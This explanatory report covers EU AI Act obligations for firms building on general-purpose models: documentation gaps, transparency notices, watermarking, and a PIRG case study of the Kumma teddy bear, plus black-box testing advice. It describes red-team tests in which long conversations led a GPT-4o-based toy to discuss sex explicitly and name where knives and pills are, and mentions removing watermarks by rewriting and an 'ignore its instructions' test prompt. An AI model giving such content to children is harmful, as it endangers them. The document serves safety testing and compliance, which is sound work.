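The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of rules that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its template, the *Model Documentation Form*, shows which information is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Model providers are supposed to give downstream providers their part without being asked, while the authorities get theirs only on request.

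The Form gives downstream providers less information than they might expect from Annex XII. The annex mentions the number of parameters, but under the Form only the AI Office receives the exact number, and everyone else gets a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. For the origin of the training data, the model provider ticks categories such as web crawling, user data and publicly available datasets, and describes in general terms how it cleaned and processed the data. For intended uses, it may list either what the model is for or what customers may not do with it, so a firm that receives only the prohibited uses may not learn what the model does well.

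The Form recommends a length for most descriptions. These lengths total about 1,100 words for the descriptions that go to downstream providers and a further 1,900 for those that only authorities receive.

The twelve-person firm with the repair-letter software would want to read several of the fields reserved for authorities. One describes the main characteristics of the data, including its languages and regions, and another describes what the model provider did about identifiable biases in it. Both could help the firm guess whether the model will mishandle letters written in clumsy German.

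The Form has no field for test results, error rates or known failures, even among the fields for authorities. Yet Article 53 requires the technical documentation for authorities to include the results of the model's evaluation. For models with systemic risk, the code's separate chapter on safety and security covers the additional documentation. For other models, a provider could complete the whole Form and arguably still not meet the article's requirements.

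A downstream provider can ask the model maker for more information. The code's *Transparency Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to publish a contact address for such requests and answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. They must provide the information only if the downstream provider needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its product and to meet its duties under the AI Act. They may still protect trade secrets. When they update the documentation, they must keep the old versions until ten years after the model's release.

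A precise request is most likely to get a useful answer. The twelve-person firm could ask whether the provider has compared the model's ratings of texts by native and non-native speakers of German, and what it found. The provider could easily answer a general question about bias with a link to the model card. If the provider has never made the comparison, it can say so, and the firm then knows that it has to run the test itself.

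The 14-day limit binds only companies that signed the code, because Article 53 has no deadline of its own. Euronews reported 26 early signatories in August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the documentation duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. They must still comply with Article 53 where it applies to their models, but they have no fixed deadline for answering a firm that writes to them.

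### How much makers publish

University researchers regularly publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure what model makers disclose. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier.

The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators as they were and made several others stricter, so a company could disclose the same things as before and lose points. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed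 to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that had not submitted one.

Thirty-six of the 100 indicators concern what happens "downstream", meaning after release. Companies earned about half of the points for these indicators on average, but scores varied greatly by topic.

| Downstream topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Protections for products built on the model | 75% |
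| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Who uses the model and for what products | 29% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% |

A downstream provider can therefore usually find out what it may not do with the model and how to guard against attacks. It has more trouble finding out how others use the model and what has gone wrong. Sometimes the maker doesn't know either. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, say they lack information about how their customers use the models. The index gives points for such admissions if the company names the party that has the information, so a high score doesn't mean a downstream provider will find the facts it wants.

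Test results are common but hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. This matters to a small firm because a model may do well on questions it has seen before and worse on the firm's own letters. Companies published less about risks. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch.

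The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more on the downstream topics. A small firm choosing between models could consider disclosure as well as price.

### Eight questions from a small firm

Suppose the twelve-person firm is considering Claude 4, which was Anthropic's flagship model in mid-2025 and which Wan and colleagues scored. The answers below date from 2025, and Free Systems lists seven newer Anthropic models, but the answers show how much a leading company's documents covered. The middle column lists what the EU code provides without a special request.

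| The firm's question | Standard documentation under the code | Anthropic's public documents on Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| May we use the model for this purpose? | Yes | Yes |
| How often does it make mistakes in each language? | No | Not scored; no breakdown of the languages in the training data |
| How well does it do our task? | No | Partly: general test results that outsiders cannot fully reproduce |
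| What failures does the maker know about? | No | Partly: results of risk tests before release |
| Will we learn of changes? | Partly: updated documentation | Partly: a change log |
| Where does the training data come from? | Partly: broad categories | Partly: 3 of 12 points on how the maker acquired data |
| How long does the maker keep our customers' text? | No | Not in enough detail to earn the point |
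| What protections should we add? | No | Yes |

The public documents answer two of the eight questions and part of four others. The answers are best on what the maker wants the customer to do, such as follow the usage rules or add filters, and weakest on how the model performs for particular people.

Anthropic has never seen the letters or the firm's instructions, so it could not fully answer the question about the firm's own task even if it published everything. The firm has to measure this itself. A maker can answer the question about languages by testing one model in twenty languages and publishing the results for every customer. It could also test in general for errors with clumsy German, but their effect on repair ratings depends on the firm's instructions.

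All 13 companies published a change log, but Wan and colleagues name six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, that did not disclose how they number and retire versions. A customer of one of these six may find it hard to know whether it is still using the version it tested.

For a high-risk product, these gaps are also a legal problem. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) warns that missing information from the model provider can keep a firm from collecting the evidence it needs to show compliance. Staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo co-wrote the paper.

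### Can the firm tell whether the model is lawful?

Firms also need these documents to meet their duties under data protection law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, expects a firm that uses another company's model to assess whether that company developed it lawfully (Opinion 28/2024). For a language model, this means asking what personal data the maker used for training and what legal ground it had for using them.

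The *Model Documentation Form* gives the firm very little information. The ticked categories may reveal that the maker used web pages and its own users' data, but not whose data it used or on what legal ground. Two other fields cover how the maker obtained its data, including its rights to data from third parties, and how it detected unsuitable sources, including personal data that it could not lawfully process. Both fields would be central to the assessment, but only authorities receive them. The authority that receives them under the AI Act may not be the one that enforces data protection law.

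The firm can send the model provider a question about data protection, but it may not be able to rely on the code's 14-day limit. The provider could argue that the question falls outside Article 53 and the code, which mention only duties under the AI Act. Recital 101 of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, is broader and describes the documentation as a help with duties under the AI Act "or other regulations".

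That leaves the firm with the public summary of training content, the provider's answers, and any decisions by courts or authorities about the model. It can collect these, record why it found them sufficient, and check again when it changes models. This would show that the firm took the question seriously, but not that the training was lawful, because most of the evidence would be the provider's own statements.

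### The case for secrecy, and ways around it

Model makers have several reasons for withholding information. Their choice of data and use of computing power may give them an advantage over competitors. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage makers from naming their training sources, and that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A published list of risks could also help customers who sue over harm, and detailed descriptions of a model's defences might help people who want to defeat them.

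Article 53 of the Act protects trade secrets and intellectual property when a model provider gives information to downstream providers. It does not include this protection for technical documentation given to authorities, but they must keep what they receive confidential.

IBM's example weakens the commercial argument. The company earned every point for disclosure about data, computing power and the other resources behind its model, and it still sells the model to businesses. But IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to lose from disclosure. Wan and colleagues find that makers are most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

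The security argument for withholding information is also weaker than it appears. Eight of the 13 companies describe how they protect their models' weights from theft. Two of the eight, Anthropic and Google, cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that publishing a general description of this kind reduces security little, if at all.

Most of these arguments concern how a maker built its model, but the small firm mainly needs to know how the model behaves. An error rate for letters by non-native speakers does not reveal a training method, and any paying customer could measure that rate. Fear of bad publicity or lawsuits is a poor reason for a maker to withhold the figure from a firm whose customers will suffer the errors.

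Details of an unrepaired security weakness are still too sensitive to share with customers, even in confidence. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the code requires recipients to keep the documentation confidential and secure, but a popular model has thousands of business customers, and any one of them could leak the details. The duty of confidentiality might also prevent the twelve-person firm from passing a warning on to the housing association.

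Giving such information only to a regulator avoids most of this risk, and the Form already works this way for details of training. An authority can use the information to act against the model provider or to judge a product built on the model. This arrangement is less useful to a firm that wants to prevent a fault before the sale. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for strictly necessary items, so it will not routinely hold everything a firm might want checked.

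A trusted third party, which Schnurr also proposes for sensitive information, could be more useful to small firms. It could test a model in several languages with the maker's help and publish the error rates, while keeping the methods and any dangerous details private. Five of the companies in the index already name outside parties they hired to evaluate risks, and IBM gives a third party direct access to its training data. However, an evaluator that the maker chooses and pays is less independent because it has a reason to please the maker.

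The Act offers a simpler remedy, because Article 53 lets the European Commission amend Annexes XI and XII by a delegated act, without a new law, to reflect technological developments. The Commission could add test results by language and known failures to the list of what model makers must give downstream providers. Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to lead makers to disclose more on many of the topics where they now disclose least. A firm of twelve people has little power to press its supplier for this information, so a requirement to provide it would help.

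## Telling people they face an AI system and marking what it generates

Many small firms will never sell a high-risk system, but most firms that build on a language or image model must comply with Article 50 of the AI Act. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers systems that converse with people or generate text, images, audio or video, whatever their risk class. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to Article 50. A firm can meet one of the article's two main duties, telling people they are dealing with an AI system, by writing a short notice. It may again need the model provider's help to meet the other, marking what its product generates.

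### Who has to do what

| Paragraph | Who has to act | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | This is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated or altered content so that software can detect it | The system only does standard editing or makes no substantial change |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people that a system infers their emotions, or sorts them into categories, from biometric data | The law permits the use against crime |
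| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | For text, someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility |

The twelve-person firm with the repair-letter software therefore has the first two duties, and the housing association has the others if it uses AI in these ways. For example, the association must tell callers if software judges from their voices whether they are angry. It does not have to disclose software that judges the mood of a typed letter, because the definition covers only biometric data.

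The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each duty with examples. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

The notice duty had no transition period, even for products already on sale. Existing products had extra time, until 2 December, to start marking their output, as Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Nobody has to mark content generated before August.

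The extra time depended on the product's age, not the model's. A firm that launched a text tool on 10 August had to mark its output at once, even if the tool ran on an older model that had no watermark yet. Four days later, Anthropic was still promising to watermark its older models "over the coming months" (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026).

### A notice the firm can write alone

Suppose the twelve-person firm adds a chat window where tenants report faults and get answers from the model. Each tenant must learn by the start of the conversation that they are talking to an AI system. A line beside the text box is enough, and the Commission's sample wording is "You are interacting with an AI system".

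The European Commission rejects several common substitutes for telling people they are dealing with AI: a notice in the terms and conditions, a general statement that the website uses AI, and a chatbot merely calling itself an "assistant". On the telephone, the system must say that it is AI, because a tone alone is not enough.

A firm can omit the notice only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI system. Coding assistants sold only to professional developers and internal tools for properly trained staff pass this test, but helpdesk chatbots do not.

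One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including complaints handling. A tenant asking why her boiler is still broken after nine days is close to making a complaint, so the firm would be wise to repeat the notice. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. The firm can instruct the model to do this but cannot be sure it always will. A permanent label displayed by the firm's own code avoids that risk.

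The original product drafts replies for employees to send. It does not need a notice to tenants if employees properly review the drafts, but merely giving them the chance to review is not enough. The firm's duty therefore depends partly on how carefully its customer's employees review drafts, which the firm cannot see. It could automatically add a notice to every reply sent without an employee's approval, but this would miss replies that employees approve without reading.

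If the software also writes to plumbers to arrange visits, it must disclose that it is AI and whom it represents. If the firm does not know in advance whether a person or another program will read the message, it must design the system to disclose this wherever a person is reasonably likely to be involved.

### Which output needs a mark

The marking duty covers the firm's draft replies but not its urgency ratings, because the Commission exempts short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. It also exempts source code, grammar correction, transcription and translation. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

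A narrow exemption covers business applications if the output is strictly technical, only a limited group of staff may use it, and nobody intends it to leave the company. A firm must meet all three conditions, and a letter to a tenant fails at least the last.

The provider must also ensure that people who come across the content have a way to detect the mark. The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, observes that no current technology meets all four requirements.

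### How the marks work and what removes them

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to comply. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models. According to IPTC, providers that follow it should combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, and can also add fingerprinting or logging.

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, stating that AI made or altered the content. The provider signs the note cryptographically so that software can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. The usual standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The note is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, saves the file again or converts it to another format.

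A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it can be many pixel changes too small to see. Text has less room for hidden changes, so the usual method alters how the model chooses words. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind.

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", either "grey" or "overcast" could come next, and the model normally uses a random number to choose. A watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but software with the key can check whether the choices match the key more closely than they would by chance.

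A simplified example with invented numbers shows why watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose the key gives each candidate word a 0 or a 1, reassigned at random at every position, and word selection favours 1s. Words in a person's text would have a 1 half the time, and words in watermarked text perhaps 70% of the time. Over 20 free choices, watermarked text would score about 14, but a person's text would score that high by chance about once in 17 cases. Over 200 choices, watermarked text would score about 140, and a person's text would score that high less than once in 100 million cases.

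Factual passages also carry a weaker mark, because there is often only one right word. Anthropic says light editing probably leaves enough of the pattern to detect, but a complete rewrite removes it. The researcher Raschka points out that someone could do the rewriting with a model that adds no watermark, though the text may get worse.

Anthropic found in internal tests that watermarking did not make text worse, although critics have argued that it must. Anthropic also reports that Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked part of Gemini's traffic. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, says quality suffers only in texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, as Uuk reports in *The Watermarking Era* (2026). The firm's typical messages, such as a reply promising a tenant a plumber on Tuesday, are much shorter than that, so they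 are the kind of text for which watermarks work worst.

A detected mark is also weak evidence of who wrote a text. Anthropic watermarks translations because the model generates every word of them, although the Commission does not require translations to be marked. As Axios noted in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), communications staff who draft a press release themselves and then use Claude to clean it up or translate it could leave an AI watermark in it.

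### What current products carry

According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the code's section on marking by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. These four may still mark their output, but a firm that builds on their models cannot assume that they follow the code.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the most specific published account of these products, lists 19 models whose text carries a watermark, including when a firm uses them through Anthropic's developer interface. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or either of two similar settings. A firm that lowered the temperature of Claude Haiku 4.5 to get more consistent answers may therefore have weakened the mark without knowing it.

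The choice of cloud host also affects which marks the output can carry. Claude's text watermark also covers text generated on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but signed metadata is available only where the host offers Claude's file-generation features.

Detection lags behind marking. Anyone can check a file for Claude's metadata with a free tool, but Anthropic limits its text detector to regulators, media, researchers and similar bodies, and to selected businesses that must check their own output. A tenant who wants to know whether Claude wrote a letter cannot use the detector. Anthropic considers this consistent with its commitments under the code, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that people who may be exposed to the content should have a means of detection. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) reports that Meta has launched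 a research demo that checks whether an image came from Meta AI. The United Nations University notes that Google's SynthID covers text, photos, audio and video.

For now, someone checking a text with no visible mark has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, through either a shared standard or a public signpost in the content that identifies the right detector.

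These are mostly the companies' own statements about which models support marks. They do not show how often a detector finds the mark after a letter has passed through another firm's product. The twelve-person firm can test this for files by generating a hundred, sending them through its normal export and checking what remains of the marks. To run the same test on text, it first needs access to the detector.

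### When the model supplies no mark

The European Commission allows a downstream provider to rely on marking by the model provider or a third party, but the downstream provider must still be able to show that the marking and the means of detecting it comply. Article 50 does not apply to models as such, and the Commission only encourages model providers to build marks in, so a small firm cannot use the article to demand a watermark from its model provider.

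If the model returns unmarked images, the firm has a good alternative, which is to mark them itself. Suppose it also sells a tool that edits photographs of flats for letting advertisements. The firm can sign each image's metadata and run the image through separate watermarking software before the customer gets it. It must also check that its own compression or resizing does not remove either mark.

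Text is harder to watermark, because the watermark has to influence each word as the model generates it. A firm that receives only finished text cannot add this kind of mark. It could use a second model to rewrite every reply with a watermark, but that costs money and may introduce errors.

It could instead store a fingerprint of every reply, which is a short string calculated from the text, and run a page where people paste in a letter to check it. This would work even for very short replies, though a simple version would fail if someone changed a word. The Act's preamble mentions logging and fingerprints as possible techniques, but the code treats them only as an addition to other marks. A firm that used only these techniques would therefore have to persuade the authority that they were enough.

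The firm might also argue that marking is not technically feasible on its chosen model. The guidelines partly support this argument, because they allow for the product's technical architecture and do not require solutions that are unavailable on the market. But they treat feasibility as objective, regardless of the individual provider's resources. Several companies sell models that mark their output, so an authority could reasonably reply that the firm should switch to one of them. A firm therefore has reason to check that a model has a working watermark before choosing it.

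A small firm can sign the code too. About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and new companies, according to the European Commission. If a firm signs, authorities will mainly check whether it follows the code. A firm that does not sign should expect more requests for information and should compare its own measures with the code's. But signing is risky if the firm has not confirmed that its supplier can provide the marks the firm is promising.

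### Labels that people can see

Deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can recognise without any tool, so machine-readable marks do not fulfil this duty. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The duty applies even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone.

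If a letting agent uses the firm's image tool to add a balcony that a flat does not have, the picture is a deepfake and the agent must label it, though a label would not make a misleading advertisement lawful. Adjusting the brightness would normally need no label. The firm can help by putting a visible label on heavily altered pictures by default, perhaps one of the icons the EU offers for this purpose.

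For text, the duty covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. A housing association that posts an AI-written warning about bacteria in the water supply would probably have to label it, unless someone has properly reviewed the text, beyond checking its grammar, and the association takes editorial responsibility. If the association commissions the warning from an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, the association is not the deployer, so the duty does not apply to it.

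## A talking teddy bear built on GPT-4o

The Singapore company FoloToy sells a stuffed bear called Kumma for $99. When a child holds down a button in the bear's paw and speaks, FoloToy's software sends the words to a language model, and a speaker in the bear plays the reply. In autumn 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which FoloToy could not inspect. Buyers could choose another model on FoloToy's website. If FoloToy sold the bear in the EU, it would be a downstream provider under the AI Act, like the twelve-person firm with the repair-letter software.

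The bear told children they were talking to AI by introducing itself as "your best AI friend", but problems arose later in the conversation.

### How PIRG tested the toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. For the 2025 edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside. One, a small plastic robot, could not hold an internet connection long enough to be worth testing. The other three were Kumma; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio (unrelated to xAI's model of that name); and Miko 3, a robot on wheels with a screen.

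The researchers asked each toy a list of questions. They asked where to find dangerous household objects, brought up sex, drugs and violence, and told the toy they had to leave, to see whether it would try to make them stay. They asked about mature topics at the start of a conversation and again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. No children took part, but specialists in child development reviewed the method.

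| Topic | Kumma (GPT-4o) | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous household objects | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches |
| Mature topics, early in a conversation | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Usually said it was not sure and changed the subject | Usually referred the child to an adult |
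| Mature topics, after ten minutes or more | Discussed sex in explicit detail | Kept to its limits | Could not hold a conversation longer than a few exchanges |

In the long conversations, Kumma raised sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned and became increasingly explicit. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions, but a four-year-old can ask where the knives are. The toys also gave different answers when asked the same question again, so the published conversations do not show how often the toys fail.

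Kumma's owners could switch models. When the researchers chose Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral AI, the bear gave unusually detailed instructions for lighting a match. Murray and colleagues do not compare Mistral Large with GPT-4o question by question, so their results don't show which was safer. Still, the results show that a toymaker who offers a choice of models has to test the toy with each one.

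### Why the long conversations went wrong

A chatbot normally sends the model the whole conversation with each new question, so the next reply depends on everything the user and the bear have already said, and a user can move towards a forbidden topic in small steps. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

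Miko 3 avoided this problem because it did not retain what it was told. When a researcher told the robot his favourite colour and then asked what it was, it could not answer. Murray and colleagues point out that this makes the toy less engaging but leaves fewer ways for an unsuitable topic to come up.

Curio's toy rocket, Grok, kept to its limits even in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so the rocket may well run on an OpenAI model too, though Curio does not disclose which model it uses. If it does, the rocket and the bear probably behaved differently because of what each toymaker added.

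Miko 3 also had a fault that testing a language model alone would not reveal. Its speech recognition sometimes transcribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over. The robot then talked about the game to a user whose age was set to 5.

### Suspension, audit and return

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for breaking its policies, but did not disclose the terms of the suspension, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Futurism reported that FoloToy at first withdrew only Kumma, then stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit of the whole range.

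FoloToy put the toys back on sale before the end of the month, after what it called a "full week" of review and testing. It is unclear which model Kumma used after that. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 in the menu on FoloToy's website. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access, so the restoration reported in the article's title is unconfirmed. Four months later, FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

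Both statements could be true. FoloToy might have advertised a model it did not use, or opened a new account under another name without OpenAI noticing. PIRG also considered whether the bear might run on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but GPT-5.1 is not one of those, so the advertisement would still have been wrong. A parent who had read about the suspension could not find out which model the bear used.

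The bear had improved when PIRG tested it again in December 2025. It no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy credits stricter rules on topics, which it enforces in its own cloud software whatever the underlying model. Landymore suspected that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o. FoloToy seems to have changed both at about the same time, so outsiders cannot separate the effects. The cause matters because FoloToy's filters would stay in place if it changed models again, but improvements that came from the current model might be lost. FoloToy could find the cause by asking the bear PIRG's questions with the filters switched off.

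### What the toymaker could find, and what only OpenAI knew

PIRG needed only a bear, a list of questions and a few afternoons for its tests. FoloToy could have run the same conversations on every model it offered before it sold any toys. It also had a hint about where to look, because OpenAI had publicly warned about long conversations. Simpler checks would have turned up other faults. Kumma had no age setting and made no noticeable use of what parents entered about their child. FoloToy also advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience, but Murray and colleagues found that parents could not use it for that.

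FoloToy had several remedies that did not require inspecting the model. It could have cleared the conversation every few exchanges, as Miko 3 in effect did, or passed each reply through a second filter before the bear spoke it. It could also have removed any model it had not tested.

Only OpenAI could have known how fast GPT-4o's safeguards weakened during a conversation. The August statement, as Murray and colleagues quote it, doesn't give the number of exchanges after which the weakening starts, and a toymaker would want that number when deciding when to clear the conversation. The EU code's Model Documentation Form would not supply it either. When PIRG found the fault in Kumma, OpenAI could have warned any other toymakers it knew were using the model, though it may not have known all of them.

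OpenAI also knew what its own monitoring had detected. It told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Yet the suspension came only after PIRG's report, and OpenAI's statements about it do not explain whether the monitoring had missed such conversations. A passage about sex may be acceptable in an app for adults, and a model provider may be unable to tell from the text alone that it comes from a teddy bear, so the provider has to know what the product is.

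### What model providers ask a new developer

In March 2026 PIRG examined whether AI companies know what developers are building with their models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG's staff signed up as developers with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the developers wanted to build and whether it was for minors.

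PIRG staff then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* names the three as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the one company that asked about minors did not prevent staff from building the chatbot either. The experiment covered only the first 15 minutes of use on a test account, and a provider might look more closely at a toy with thousands of owners as traffic grows.

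PIRG also searched for toys already on sale and found more than two dozen whose sellers said they ran on leading models, according to NBC News. Sellers of more than 20 of them named ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Sellers of at least five named Google's Gemini, which Google forbids developers to use in products for minors. These counts rely on advertisements, so they may include toys that don't use the model named and miss toys that use one without mentioning it.

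OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. PIRG mainly objects that these limits seem to stop applying once another company puts the model into a toy. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, says the model companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away".

OpenAI rejects this. After the Kumma report, it said that it bans every developer from exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors, and that "we monitor and enforce" the ban, as quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. In March it added that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to help protect minors. Its policies require developers to keep unsuitable content away from children.

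OpenAI's division of labour has some merit. The toymaker knows the age of its customers and can add filters that would be absurd in a general chatbot, and Curio's rocket suggests a toymaker can do this fairly well. Murray and colleagues see possible benefits for children, such as help with learning a language, which a complete ban would rule out. But the arrangement works only if the toymaker does its part, and PIRG found little sign that anyone checks beforehand. OpenAI's rule specified the result FoloToy had to achieve, but PIRG could not establish whether developers have to use OpenAI's detection tools.

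Cross has suggested a modest first step, a list of every developer who says it is making something for children. Dishonest developers would stay off the list, but a provider could still send the honest ones its advice on long conversations and apply stricter classifiers to their traffic. To go further, the provider could ask for test results before a toy goes on sale, including results from hour-long conversations. This testing would take a small toymaker a few days and would have revealed Kumma's problems.

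### What the suspension achieved

A suspension can work faster than a recall. Kumma needs to reach a model over the internet, so OpenAI could cut off access to its models even for bears already sold. But the menu also offered Mistral's model, so a bear that lost GPT-4o could presumably have kept talking by using that instead.

A year later the bear was still behaving well. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off unsuitable conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The suspension may be part of the reason, but it came in the same fortnight as worldwide bad publicity and a halt to FoloToy's sales. Publicity alone did not fix the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children as young as three. Its maker promised a thorough review after PIRG criticised it in December 2025,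 but the bunny gave explicit answers again in 2026. The GoLabs AI Panda, a newcomer, also gave explicit answers. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, a weakness OpenAI had described 15 months earlier.

Other testers have found similar faults in AI toys, so suspending one developer does not fix the rest of the market. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for families, judged 27% of the outputs in its tests unsuitable for children, although every toy had safeguards.

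### Shops and lawmakers step in

In the United States, the pressure on toymakers now comes from politicians and retailers instead of model providers. In March 2026, two senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were marketing unsuitable AI toys to parents (Senator Duckworth's office, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged that November (Belsky, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, 2026).

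On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed the toys were safe. They had counted over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many were advertised for three-year-olds, although the age setting in their listings was 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires outside sellers to obey the law. Ten days later, it was pulling many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

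A shop is well placed to demand tests because it receives the finished toy, with the model, filters and speech recognition working together. It can have someone talk to the bear for an hour without the model provider's help. But the model and most of the filters run on remote servers, and the toymaker can replace either after the toy has passed. FoloToy repaired Kumma this way, and another company could make a safe toy unsafe just as easily, so a shop would have to repeat its tests.

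Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* offers state legislators a model bill to ban AI toys, and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports renewed calls in December for state bans. California is due to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s on 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) on the toy-trade blog toynews-online.biz. If the pause takes effect as the blog describes, it will apply to toymakers regardless of their safety records, so Kumma could not be sold there even after a year without incident.

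## What tests through an interface can and cannot show

PIRG found Kumma's faults by talking to the bear, and any firm that builds on a closed model can test its own product much the same way. A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so it needs no help from the model provider. It can measure common faults well but is much worse at ruling out rare ones, and its results can go out of date without the firm noticing.

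### Testing the whole product

The twelve-person firm should test the finished housing software, because its instructions, filters and code affect what a tenant receives as much as the model does. It could start with 300 real repair letters, used with permission and with names removed, and ask two experienced housing officers to rate each letter's urgency before they see the software's rating. The firm cannot expect the model to rate urgency reliably on letters where the officers disagree.

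The test letters should resemble the ones tenants send, including some in clumsy German, some in dialect, and some dictated into a phone during a leak. The firm should also test the misuse it can expect, such as tenants describing a dripping tap as an emergency or telling the software to ignore its instructions and answer with a 5. To check for bias, it can include pairs of letters that describe the same problem in fluent and in clumsy German.

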